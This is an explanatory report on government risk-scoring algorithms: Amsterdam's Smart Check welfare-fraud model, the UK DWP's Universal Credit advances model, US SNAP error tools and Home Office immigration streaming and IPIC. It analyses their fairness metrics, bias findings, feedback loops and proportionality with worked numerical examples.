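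The new model, Smart Check, would take over the caseworker's first selection. The city hoped the model would send fewer people to investigators and find more errors among those it did send. Officials expected it to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The city used an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information, so staff can see what raised a score. The model used 15 pieces of information, including a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out nationality, gender and age, and the designers tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one official then checked whether the flag made sense, a second investigated and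 a third made the formal decision. Staff also had instructions and training to guard against automation bias.

The training data were weaker than the design. They came from about 3,400 past investigations, so the model learned from cases that caseworkers had already found suspicious. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

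In late 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. Its members thought it was disproportionate to process everyone's data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and discriminatory to use age as a risk factor. The city removed age and some other variables and carried on. Its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project. The elected city council heard about it only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin.

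### What counts as an equal error rate

The city first tested the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts investigated the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained the results by sending its own tests to the city, which ran them on the confidential data and returned totals for each group. The figures for the original model show why "equally accurate for everyone" is hard to define:

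| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three rows show the model treating non-Dutch applicants worse. The last row shows the opposite, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose the second measure because it saw needless investigations as a burden that each group should share equally.

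No adjustment could have equalised all four rows. For any group:

share wrongly flagged = share worth investigating × share of those that the model catches × wrong flags per correct flag

Suppose the model catches 60% of the cases worth investigating in both groups and makes one wrong flag for every two correct ones. If 60% of the first group is worth investigating, the model wrongly flags 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.5 = 18% of that group. If 45% of the second group is worth investigating, it wrongly flags 13.5%. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but a larger share of the first group is investigated needlessly.

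The table implies that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants in Amsterdam's data counted as worth investigating. That gap depended on officials' judgements, so it may not reflect a real difference between the groups.

Reducing bias on one measure increases it on another when a model makes mistakes and cannot be made more accurate, which was the city's situation. Lighthouse Reports goes further and says this always happens, but a model that made no mistakes would bring the last three rows to zero for everyone, and only the first would still differ.

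### Reweighting the data

In the first test, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts during training. In an invented example, officials marked 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants as worth investigating. If nationality were unrelated to the outcome, there would be 50 in each group. One standard method therefore gives each of the 40 a weight of 50/40, or 1.25, and each of the 60 a weight of 50/60, or 0.83. Among the applicants who weren't marked, each Western applicant gets a weight of 0.83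 and each non-Western applicant 1.25. The weighted data contain no link between nationality and outcome, so the model is less likely to rely on features that stand in for nationality.

On the test data, the correction made Western and non-Western applicants almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction also substantially widened the gap in the last row of the table, the share of flags that were mistaken. Full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, did even worse. The city had not looked at parents in its own bias analysis, and it made no attempt to correct the bias against men.

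Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, predicted problems of this kind. He wrote that the model might treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Each further division leaves fewer people in the group, which makes bias harder to detect.

### Why the city stopped

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

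| Stage | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, test | Non-Dutch | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, test | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The bias had changed direction. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was hardly better at finding cases worth investigating.

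The model flagged too many people because it had learned from data in which most cases were worth investigating, which made its cut-off of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants. Raising the cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations. Lighthouse Reports found no similarly simple explanation for the reversal of the bias.

Some of the 22% gap between women and men may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants, a gap of that size would mean about 132 women and 108 men were wrongly flagged. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in eleven even if the model treated both sexes alike. The assumed numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that the pilot was too small to show whether the model was biased against women.

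The city's account is milder than the journalists'. According to the municipal research platform openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim about false positives is hard to reconcile with the group figures the city gave Lighthouse Reports. The model replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so there were no caseworker results on the same applications to compare it with.

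According to both accounts, the city could not show that the model was free of discrimination, which was its condition for continuing. De Zwart recommended ending the project in early November 2023. Project manager Paul de Koning and others on the team wanted about another year of testing. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

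### Whether such screening can be made fair

De Zwart thinks Smart Check failed because the idea was wrong. The city had run the bias tests, consulted the experts and assessed the effects on human rights, and it still produced a system it could not defend. He questions whether a government may use other people's past behaviour to decide whom to suspect, and asks why the city did not build a model to find people entitled to assistance who have not applied. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, had distrusted the plan from the start and was not surprised by the result. In May 2026 a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026).

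The project can also be seen as a successful test. Amsterdam wrote down what would count as failure, measured it and withdrew the model after a few months and 1,600 applications. The national model ran for more than six years and selected over 80,000 people before anyone seriously examined its output as a whole. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to relying on those officials. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that this was also a decision to accept a biased process.

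The second reading seems to fit the evidence better, but with a large reservation, because one failed model, trained on a few thousand doubtful labels and tested on a small pilot, cannot show that fair screening is impossible. It does show that a model can pass a careful bias test and then fail on live cases, so an agency that tests only before launch would have learned nothing from Amsterdam's pilot. Most agencies have not gone even that far. The data protection authority, looking back on 2023, saw hardly any improvement since the inquiry into the childcare scandal, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

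A draft letter from 2024, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, describes a plan to test the officials as well. The city would continue to check people when something looked suspicious, but would also check some at random. Comparing the results would help show whether the groups that attract more suspicion actually make more errors. The drawback is that some people would be checked without any grounds for suspicion.

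## Choosing which benefit claims to check: Universal Credit and food assistance

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to screen requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. New claimants normally wait five weeks for their first payment, and those who cannot cover their bills until then can ask for an advance of up to the estimated amount of that payment, which they repay later. The DWP found that the model picks out people of some ages and nationalities far more often than others, but kept it running. Amsterdam, by contrast, stopped using its screening model because the city could not show that it was fair.

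### How the advances model works

DWP staff used to check every claimant's circumstances at a compulsory appointment before paying an advance. The online service that followed proved easy to defraud. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that auditors found about 100,000 suspected fraudulent requests in the service's first year and a half, worth between £98 million and £147 million. The model was part of DWP's response, and the department has used it since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

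The tool is a risk model trained on the outcomes of past requests. When someone asks for an advance, the model takes details from their Universal Credit claim and estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent. If the score is above a threshold, a DWP employee reviews the available information and decides whether to pay. DWP normally pays the other requests the same day, unless a different fraud check stops them. DWP keeps secret exactly which details raise a score. It withheld 17 fields from *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its entry for the tool in the government's register of algorithms, saying that publishing them could hamper crime prevention.

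Like the Dutch officials, the employee sees no score to defer to. The employee also does not know that the model made the referral. DWP adds randomly chosen requests that the model rated as low-risk to the same queue, so staff cannot be sure that a request is suspicious just because it has reached them. How well this works depends on the proportion of random requests, which DWP has not published. If only one in twenty were random, staff would soon learn that the model had flagged most of the requests in the queue.

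Refusal of an advance is a formal decision, so the claimant can appeal. It does not end the Universal Credit claim, and the claimant may ask for another advance. But employees who do not know why a request was sent to them cannot explain the reason to the claimant. The Dutch tax authority's arrangement had the same drawback.

### Measuring the model against a random sample

A screening model can look good simply because fraud is common. If staff refuse 29 of every 100 requests that the model flags, but would also refuse 29 of every 100 requests chosen at random, the model adds nothing. DWP can find this out only by having staff check some requests that the model did not flag. If staff refuse 10 of every 100 requests in a representative sample, the model is 2.9 times better than chance at choosing what to check. These refusal rates are invented, but DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit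 Advances Model* (2025), reports a real ratio of 2.9 for the year to March 2025.

Hiding the source of a referral from staff protects both the claimant and the measurement. If staff knew which requests the model had flagged, they might examine those more thoroughly, which would raise the ratio even if the model were no better.

DWP describes its comparison sample as low-risk and high-risk requests combined "in equal proportions". Presumably this means DWP drew the same fraction of each group, which gives a sample that resembles requests as a whole. It cannot mean that each group made up half the sample, because the refusal rate for high-risk requests could then be at most twice the sample's rate, even if staff approved every low-risk request.

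Even with a ratio of 2.9, the model can miss most of the fraud. If it flags 1% of requests, it catches about 2.9% of those that staff would refuse if they checked every one.

### Which honest claimants the model refers

DWP compared how often the model referred requests from different groups, and how often staff then refused them. It counts a refusal as a correct referral. All the figures below are ratios to a comparison group, so 2 means twice as likely. The last column is calculated from DWP's figures, assuming that 30% of referrals in each comparison group are correct. DWP has not published the real share.

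| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct, once referred | Wrong referral, per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.0 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.3 |
| Couples | Single people | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.1 |
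| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 |

For non-UK nationals, the assumption means that 0.97 × 30%, or 29.1%, of referrals are correct and 70.9% are wrong, against 70% for UK nationals. Wrong referrals per request are therefore:

2.27 × 0.709 ÷ 0.700 = 2.3 times as common

The result hardly depends on the assumed 30%. It would be 2.28 with 10% and 2.37 with 60%. Honest people without UK nationality are more than twice as likely to have an official hold up their advance.

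People aged 55 to 65 do worse still, because the model refers them more often and is wrong about them more often. It refers people aged 66 and over at 49.24 times the rate of people aged 35 to 44, though DWP asks readers to treat this number with caution. People aged 66 and over make up only 0.1% of the requests, since pensioners can usually get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after a move from an older benefit. The model cannot have referred more than 100% of them, so it referred at most about 2% of people aged 35 to 44. DWP has not published the model's referral rate, but it must be low for most claimants.

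DWP judges fairness by whether the two published ratios point the same way. It calls the outcome good if the model refers a group more often and staff also refuse that group more often, or if both happen less often. Couples pass this test, but it doesn't measure how far the ratios differ. If 30% of single people's referrals are correct, only about 7% of couples' referrals are, and honest couples are slightly more likely than honest single people to face a needless check. If the figure for single people is below about 21%, honest couples are slightly less likely to face one.

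The model fails on nationality by Amsterdam's standard, under which groups should share needless investigations equally, but passes by the standard that a referral should be equally likely to be correct for each group. DWP's explanation for such gaps is that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a fraudulent request may look like an honest one from a particular group, even if that group is no more dishonest than others. That may well be true, but it does not help the honest people whom the fraudsters resemble. It also does not explain the results for older claimants, for whom DWP admits that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect". DWP promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities in both age and nationality.

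Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis had already found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained that analysis under freedom of information law.

Age is the only legally protected characteristic in the 2025 assessment. DWP analyses answers to its optional equality questions only if at least 70% of a group has responded, and too few of the people the model flagged had done so, so there are no results for sex or ethnicity. In evidence to Parliament quoted by Trendall, Amnesty International argued that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". DWP says that nationality is not itself a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act defines race to include it.

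In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens living in Britain, closed an inquiry into the model without further action. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that DWP had shown IMA staff classified evidence that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model. This is some reassurance, but the Dutch case shows how a model can disadvantage foreigners through other indicators. The IMA's conclusion that European citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage is hard to reconcile with the ratio of 2.27, unless the gap falls entirely on other foreigners. DWP's figures do not separate Europeans from other foreigners.

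### What a refusal proves, and what a referral costs

All of this assumes that the employee decides correctly. A refusal may reflect trouble with paperwork rather than fraud, as in the Dutch data. If an employee pays a skilled fraudster, a correct referral is counted as wrong. Such mistakes may also be more common for some groups than others. Staff cannot see the score, but they can presumably see who the claimant is, so if they were stricter with foreigners, the model would appear more accurate for foreigners than it was. Retraining the model on those refusals could then reinforce the stricter treatment. DWP could test this by publishing how many refused claimants later won an appeal or got an advance at the second attempt.

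A referral usually does little harm to people whom the employee approves. DWP's median delay for these requests was one day, the same as for requests held up by its other fraud checks, and a referral does not delay the main Universal Credit payment. But the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and a week's delay matters to someone with no money for food. It also leaves out honest people whom staff wrongly refused, who presumably suffered the most.

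### Whether the model is proportionate

DWP argues that it has a duty to protect public money, and that using the model is better than doing nothing or asking everyone for evidence before paying, which would delay payment to all honest claimants. It also says the model has helped cut advances fraud by more than half.

The evidence for that last claim is thin. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs from DWP's most senior official, gives the department's estimates of advances fraud as £20–85 million in 2021–22 and £0–60 million in 2024–25. These ranges overlap, and DWP infers both from wider fraud statistics because it has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure advances fraud. That is odd, since it already sends randomly selected requests to its staff, though a quick check before payment may be too shallow to measure fraud.

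Schofield also disclosed that, over three years, staff rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which saved less than £5 million. He credited DWP's improved controls as a whole with indirectly preventing much more fraud. The model may have deterred some of that fraud, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the other checks.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how many people the model affects. Seven thousand rejections in three years is about 2,300 a year. If 30% of all referrals are correct, the model refers about 7,800 requests a year, of which about 5,400 are honest. If only 10% are correct, it refers about 23,000, of which about 21,000 are honest. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a research summary by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, puts the number of requests scored at almost a million a year. On that basis,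 the model flags between 0.8% and 2.3% of requests and catches between 2% and 7% of the requests that staff would refuse if they checked every one.

The tool saves about £1.6 million a year at most, and DWP did not answer when Trendall's publication asked whether the savings exceeded the tool's cost. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that such a small return raises questions about proportionality. Big Brother Watch wants DWP to halt any model with unexplained bias.

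Halting the model might not help the groups that do badly under it if DWP still wanted to catch the same amount of fraud. DWP would have to check 2.9 times as many requests at random. Under the 30% assumption, that means about 22,600 checks a year instead of 7,800, and about 20,200 honest people delayed instead of 5,400. The disparity would disappear, but even non-UK nationals would face more checks than they do now, because 2.9 is larger than 2.27, and so, barely, would people aged 55 to 65. The case against the model therefore has to be that the fraud it catches is not worth the checks, or that DWP could build a fairer model that works as well. Both are plausible. On the published figures, the model beats random selection and does limited damage to most of the people it wrongly refers, but we can't tell whether it is worth running without knowing its cost.

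### From advances to whole claims

DWP planned to describe the retraining in an effectiveness assessment during 2026, according to Trendall. Its permanent secretary wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about that assessment on 10 July, and the committee published the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) on 3 September. The ratios in the table are for the model before the promised retraining.

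In October the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals DWP had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. Lilian Greenwood, answering for the department, said that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave none of the figures he requested (*Social Security Benefits*, Spencer and Greenwood, 2026).

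The answer can be literally true if an employee's check before payment does not count as an investigation, or if a request for an advance does not count as a claim. But DWP's own assessment says the model refers high-risk requests to staff, and it gives ratios by age for both referrals and refusals. A minister who reports only what happens after the employee's check can leave out how the model selects people.

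Greenwood's answer also mentioned the expansion of Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether people already on Universal Credit are getting the right amount. They may find overpayment, underpayment or possible fraud. This operation is much larger than the screening of advances. According to *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, an advice page by the Child Poverty Action Group, DWP planned to recruit 5,900 agents for it by March 2025. Official estimates put its savings at £581 million over the three years to that month, more than a hundred times what the advances model saved directly. Big Brother Watch expects DWP to review more than two million people by the end of the decade.

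DWP is now testing an AI model to choose which claims to review, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November. The department says staff will make all the decisions. It says the same about advances, but a mistaken referral to a case review can harm the claimant far more than a day's delay, because the review covers the whole award and can last for months.

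Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes an extreme case but does not report that software selected the claimant. DWP reviewed a 64-year-old woman's claim from August 2024 to July 2025, knowing that she had a history of suicidal thoughts. She attempted suicide because of the distress the review caused, and her doctor warned DWP that she was at risk. The review ended with a demand for nearly £2,000, although a complaints body, the Independent Case Examiner, found that DWP had given her wrong advice about her service charges.

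DWP began another review less than three months later. It is supposed to leave six months between reviews, so it apologised, then restarted the review in March 2026 and opened another in November. The Examiner upheld a second complaint that month because DWP had not followed up her requests to speak to its welfare team, and recommended an apology and £100. DWP told her the same day that there would be no more reviews. She could have appealed against the demand for repayment, but stopping DWP from selecting her again took two years, complaints and a doctor's warnings.

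We cannot tell from one case how common such harm is. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants for the first empirical study of the reviews, *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, and questioned whether DWP can keep the process fair as the scheme grows. If DWP uses a model to select people for reviews, it could copy the two best features of the advances model, the random sample and the hidden score. It would also need to measure how long honest claimants spend under review and how the review affects them, since a median payment delay would not capture most of the harm in Jane's case.

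### Finding errors in American food assistance

American states are buying similar software, mainly to find mistakes. About 36 million Americans get help with groceries from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). The states run the program, but the federal government has always paid the full cost of benefits. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 tax and spending law, most states with payment error rates of at least 6% will eventually have to pay part of that cost. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* gives the national error rate as 10.62% in fiscal year 2025 and cites a Brookings Institution estimate that 35 states could have to pay.

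The software company SAS has used this prospect to sell its SNAP product. In the company's announcement, an employee said the product had gone from a "nice-to-have" to a "must-have". Nevada has spent about $1 million on it. The product gives possible errors a risk score so that caseworkers can start with the cases most likely to contain a mistake. SAS reported that it helped Nevada's caseworkers find $130,000 in monthly overpayments in the first two months, and the state says nobody has wrongly lost or waited for benefits as a result. West Virginia has bought the same system for nearly $900,000, and Florida's legislature has set aside $4 million for machine learning.

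Michigan's tool, MiCARA, combines AI with fixed rules to check applications for inconsistencies before a caseworker approves them. In three months it carried out 17,500 reviews and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, less than $9 per review. The state says a caseworker remains responsible for every decision, but it has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case. The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has asked for evidence that the tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people whose first language is not English, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

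There is a reasonable case for these tools, because an error caught before payment does not become a debt and the software may find people who are getting too little. But the published results are weaker evidence than DWP's because they include no comparison with randomly chosen cases. Caseworkers might have found as many errors by opening the same number of files at random. Nevada's caseworkers also work from the scores, so they have less protection against automation bias than DWP's staff.

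### How the cost-sharing rule may affect checks on applicants

Under the new law, a state pays a smaller share of benefit costs if its error rate falls below certain thresholds. It pays nothing if the rate is below 6%, 5% of benefit costs if the rate is from 6% to just under 8%, 10% if it is from 8% to just under 10%, and 15% if it is 10% or higher. The rate includes both overpayments and underpayments, most of which are unintentional. It excludes cases where the state wrongly turned away eligible people, because the government measures those mistakes separately.

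An invented state shows what this can do. It pays $2 billion a year in benefits, and every household gets the same amount. Nine in ten households have steady wages, and errors affect 5% of the money they get. The rest have irregular wages, like Dana Holt's, and errors affect 40% of theirs. The state's error rate is:

0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 40% = 8.5%

It must therefore pay 10% of the cost, or $200 million. Now it asks everyone with irregular wages for extra payslips, and half of them fail to send the right papers in time and lose their benefit. The error rate becomes:

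(0.90 × 5% + 0.05 × 40%) ÷ 0.95 = 6.8%

The state now pays 5% of $1.9 billion, or $95 million. It has saved $105 million without calculating any award more accurately, and one household in twenty has lost food assistance it was entitled to. New York's paperwork rules had much the same effect in 1976. A state could use a tool that finds irregular wages to choose which households must send in payslips.

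The incentive creates this risk, but there is no evidence yet that any state has used AI in this way. States could also lower the rate by training staff or simplifying forms. The incentive is also uneven. *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, points out that Congress allowed states with particularly high error rates to postpone their payments for up to two years. The think tank warns that a state unable to afford its share might leave the programme.

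Software can also target caseworkers' mistakes instead of applicants'. Government Executive (2026) describes a SNAP tool that lets a caseworker ask how a change in a client's income or a new federal rule affects benefits, and answers in plain language with sources. The tool does not score or flag anyone. A wrong answer could still lead to a wrong award, but the caseworker can check the sources without asking the family for another document.

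## Sorting immigration cases: visa streaming, enforcement lists and detention scores

From 2015 to 2020 Britain's Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, used a program called the streaming tool to rate visa applications green, amber or red before an official decided them. Unlike the models that choose which benefit claims to check, which select only a minority of claims, the streaming tool rated every application, and the rating largely determined how much time an official spent on it.

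### What each colour changed

The chief inspector of borders and immigration examined the tool at visa offices in Istanbul and Croydon, south London. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) describes how it used a series of yes-or-no questions to rate applications green, amber or red. Green meant low risk, usually because the applicant had kept to the rules before. Amber meant thin or evenly balanced evidence, and red meant that the person's circumstances made a refusal more likely. Istanbul also had a "super green" rating for people who had travelled to Britain before and were applying in similar circumstances, and junior staff could decide those applications.

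The table covers visit visas at Croydon in January and February 2017. The last column is calculated from the daily target, assuming a 7.5-hour working day.

| Rating | Applications | Refused | Target per official per day | Minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.64% | 75 | 6 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.92% | 35 | 13 |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.41% | 25 | 18 |

Officials used the extra minutes to verify documents, check what had happened on earlier trips, telephone employers and interview sponsors in Britain. The system was sensitive to small changes. Croydon staff remembered that some green cases turned amber when someone temporarily deleted a single question, which created more work for the office and presumably longer waits for the applicants.

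Almost half of the red applications succeeded, so a red rating did not always lead to refusal. When inspectors returned to the subject in 2020, they were confident that officials did not refuse red applications automatically, according to EIN, a news service for immigration lawyers. But the refusal rates cannot show that the ratings were accurate, because officials knew the colour when they made their decisions and it could have influenced them. DWP, by contrast, hides its model's score from staff. At Croydon, officials approved 72% of red applications to settle in Britain and only 62.5% of amber ones, so the ratings ranked these applications in the wrong order. Bolt does not give the number of cases, which may have been small.

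The office's own checks gave officials a reason to agree with the tool. Managers had to review any decision that went against the colour rating, such as refusing a green application or approving a red one, but reviewed matching decisions only as part of general quality checks. Croydon had over 3,600 mismatches in two months and five managers to review them, or roughly 18 per manager per working day. When inspectors disputed some of the decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them.

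### Nationality and the feedback loop

Equality law normally forbids public authorities from treating people worse because of their nationality, but ministers can authorise exceptions in immigration. They had approved a list of nationalities whose applications officials could examine more closely, and the streaming tool was based on it. The Home Office defends this in its *Network consolidation ICIBI formal response* by pointing out that the tool combined the list with other criteria, including risk data from immigration intelligence staff and local patterns they had researched.

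The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, challenged the tool in court. They alleged, among other things, that it created a feedback loop. If officials refuse many people from one country, the country's risk rating rises. A higher rating brings more scrutiny and so more refusals, which seem to confirm the rating.

In an invented example of how this could work, countries A and B each send 10,000 applicants a year, and the two groups are equally likely to qualify. Each application is either green or red. Officials look harder at red applications and give them less benefit of the doubt, so they refuse 25% of red applications and 5% of green ones, whichever country the applicant comes from. One year, by chance, they refuse 10.5% of applicants from A and 9.5% from B.

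The tool normally rates 25 in every 100 applications red. It rates 10 more in every 100 red for each percentage point that a country's last refusal rate was above the average, and 10 fewer for each point below.

| Round | A: rated red | B: rated red | A: refused | B: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 10.5% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| 2 | 35% | 15% | 12% | 8% |
| 3 | 45% | 5% | 14% | 6% |

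At the start, officials refuse 100 more people from A than from B. After three rounds they refuse 800 more, though the applicants have not changed. Total refusals remain at 2,000 a year, so a manager who watched only the total would not notice the gap growing.

The gap doubles each time because:

new gap = old gap × 10 × (25% − 5%) = old gap × 2

If each point led the tool to rate only 4 more applications in every 100 red, the multiplier would be 0.8 and the gap would slowly disappear. A feedback loop therefore occurs only if the tool responds strongly to past refusals and officials treat the colours very differently. A list works differently because a country is either on it or not. The country's refusals might never keep rising, but they could hold it on the list indefinitely.

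The loop can continue even if every refusal is correct. Officials would refuse unqualified applicants from A while approving equally unqualified ones from B, so the statistics would still make A look worse. If officials decided a random sample of cases without seeing the colour, much as DWP's staff do, the two countries would have the same refusal rate in that sample.

The real tool had some of the features needed for a feedback loop. Bolt found that staff updated it regularly with feedback from decision makers, so past refusals could affect later ratings. Staff also used records of people who had broken their visa conditions. These are better evidence than refusals because they don't depend on a visa official's opinion, although enforcement officers will find more breaches among the groups they watch. Few errors would have been corrected from outside, since refused visitors generally had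 no right of appeal. But the Home Office did not publish the nationality list or the weight it carried, so the loop is plausible but unproven. In a later report, *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, the inspectorate (ICIBI) told the department to "demystify" the tool.

No court ruled on the tool. The Home Office agreed to withdraw it in August 2020 and promised that its replacement would not use nationality, according to Kapadia's *Immigration AI in 2025* (2025). The new system sorted visit applications by "complexity", using what the department calls person-centric attributes. The visa service processed over 1.29 million visit applications in the first nine months of 2022, according to EIN. In a statement published by ICIBI, the next chief inspector, David Neal, said he thought the new system was generally accurate in directing work.

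Removing nationality would not necessarily end the feedback loop. If the new system treats earlier travel to Britain as a sign of a simple case, as Istanbul's super green rating did, people from countries with many refusals will have had fewer chances to build that travel history.

### How IPIC chooses the next case

By the time the Home Office gave up the streaming tool, it was already using another program, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), on migrants inside the country. IPIC helps enforcement staff choose whose case to work on next and what action to consider. It has been widely used since 2019–20. Kapadia, citing the Guardian, says it processes the cases of about 41,000 people facing removal.

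The Home Office described it to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator for data protection and freedom of information, during a dispute over secrecy. According to the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), IPIC is a set of fixed rules written inside the department, and it is not trained on past cases. Work passes through it in this order:

1. A rule searches the records and includes or excludes people who meet certain conditions. An invented rule might look for people who have lost their last appeal and whose passport the department holds.
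2. Managers narrow the results to suit their priorities. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* counts ten filters, including location, and objects that nationality can be used in the same way.
3. The program puts the remaining cases in order of priority, each with a recommended action.
4. An official accepts or rejects the recommendation.
5. If the official accepts, someone must still enter the action in the main casework system before anything happens to the person.

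Privacy International, a campaign group, took a year to get the manuals and impact assessments, which came with parts blacked out. They show that the rules can use a person's nationality, ethnicity, health, vulnerabilities, criminal record, time in detention and electronic tag data. The rules can also use "associations data", which links a person to others who have been in contact with the criminal justice system. According to the group, the recommendations inform decisions about detention, removal, voluntary departure, denial of services and referral to other departments.

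The Home Office's account of what IPIC recommends is not entirely consistent. It told the ICO that the tool only indicates which case a caseworker should deal with first. But it also wrote that a rule produces a recommendation about the next action to consider, and that accepting it means "the immigration action is appropriate". The difference matters because marking a file for possible detention may influence an official's decision in a way that marking it as next in the queue would not.

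The department also said that staff do not use IPIC to decide applications, bail, bail conditions or removal directions. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* quotes training materials that mention recommendations about bail conditions, returns and the settlement scheme for European citizens. Both can be true if IPIC recommends that an official review someone's bail conditions without proposing what they should be. The ICO read the unredacted documents and agreed with the Home Office.

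A program that only ranks cases can still do harm. A person at the top of the list may be detained sooner, while someone with a strong claim to stay may wait years near the bottom without an answer. A person's place on the list is not a formal decision, and the department does not specifically tell people that a program ranked them.

### One click to accept, an explanation to reject

Officials can accept a recommendation with a single click and no explanation, but to reject one they have to tick boxes and write down their reasons. Privacy International found that they also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group calls these features design nudges and thinks that staff with targets and backlogs will rubber-stamp the list.

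The Home Office replies that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and has a person review every recommendation that could affect a migrant. Asking officials why they rejected a recommendation is also useful, since their answers can reveal a bad rule. But the department could ask for a short reason for acceptances as well as rejections. When an official can accept with one click, a later reviewer can't tell from the file whether the official thought about the case or just pressed the button.

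The design makes it easy for officials to rubber-stamp recommendations, but does not prove that they do. The most useful missing figure is the share of recommendations they accept, preferably alongside the share they accept of wrong ones planted deliberately. Experiments have tested how far officials elsewhere follow such advice, but they cannot show what Home Office staff do.

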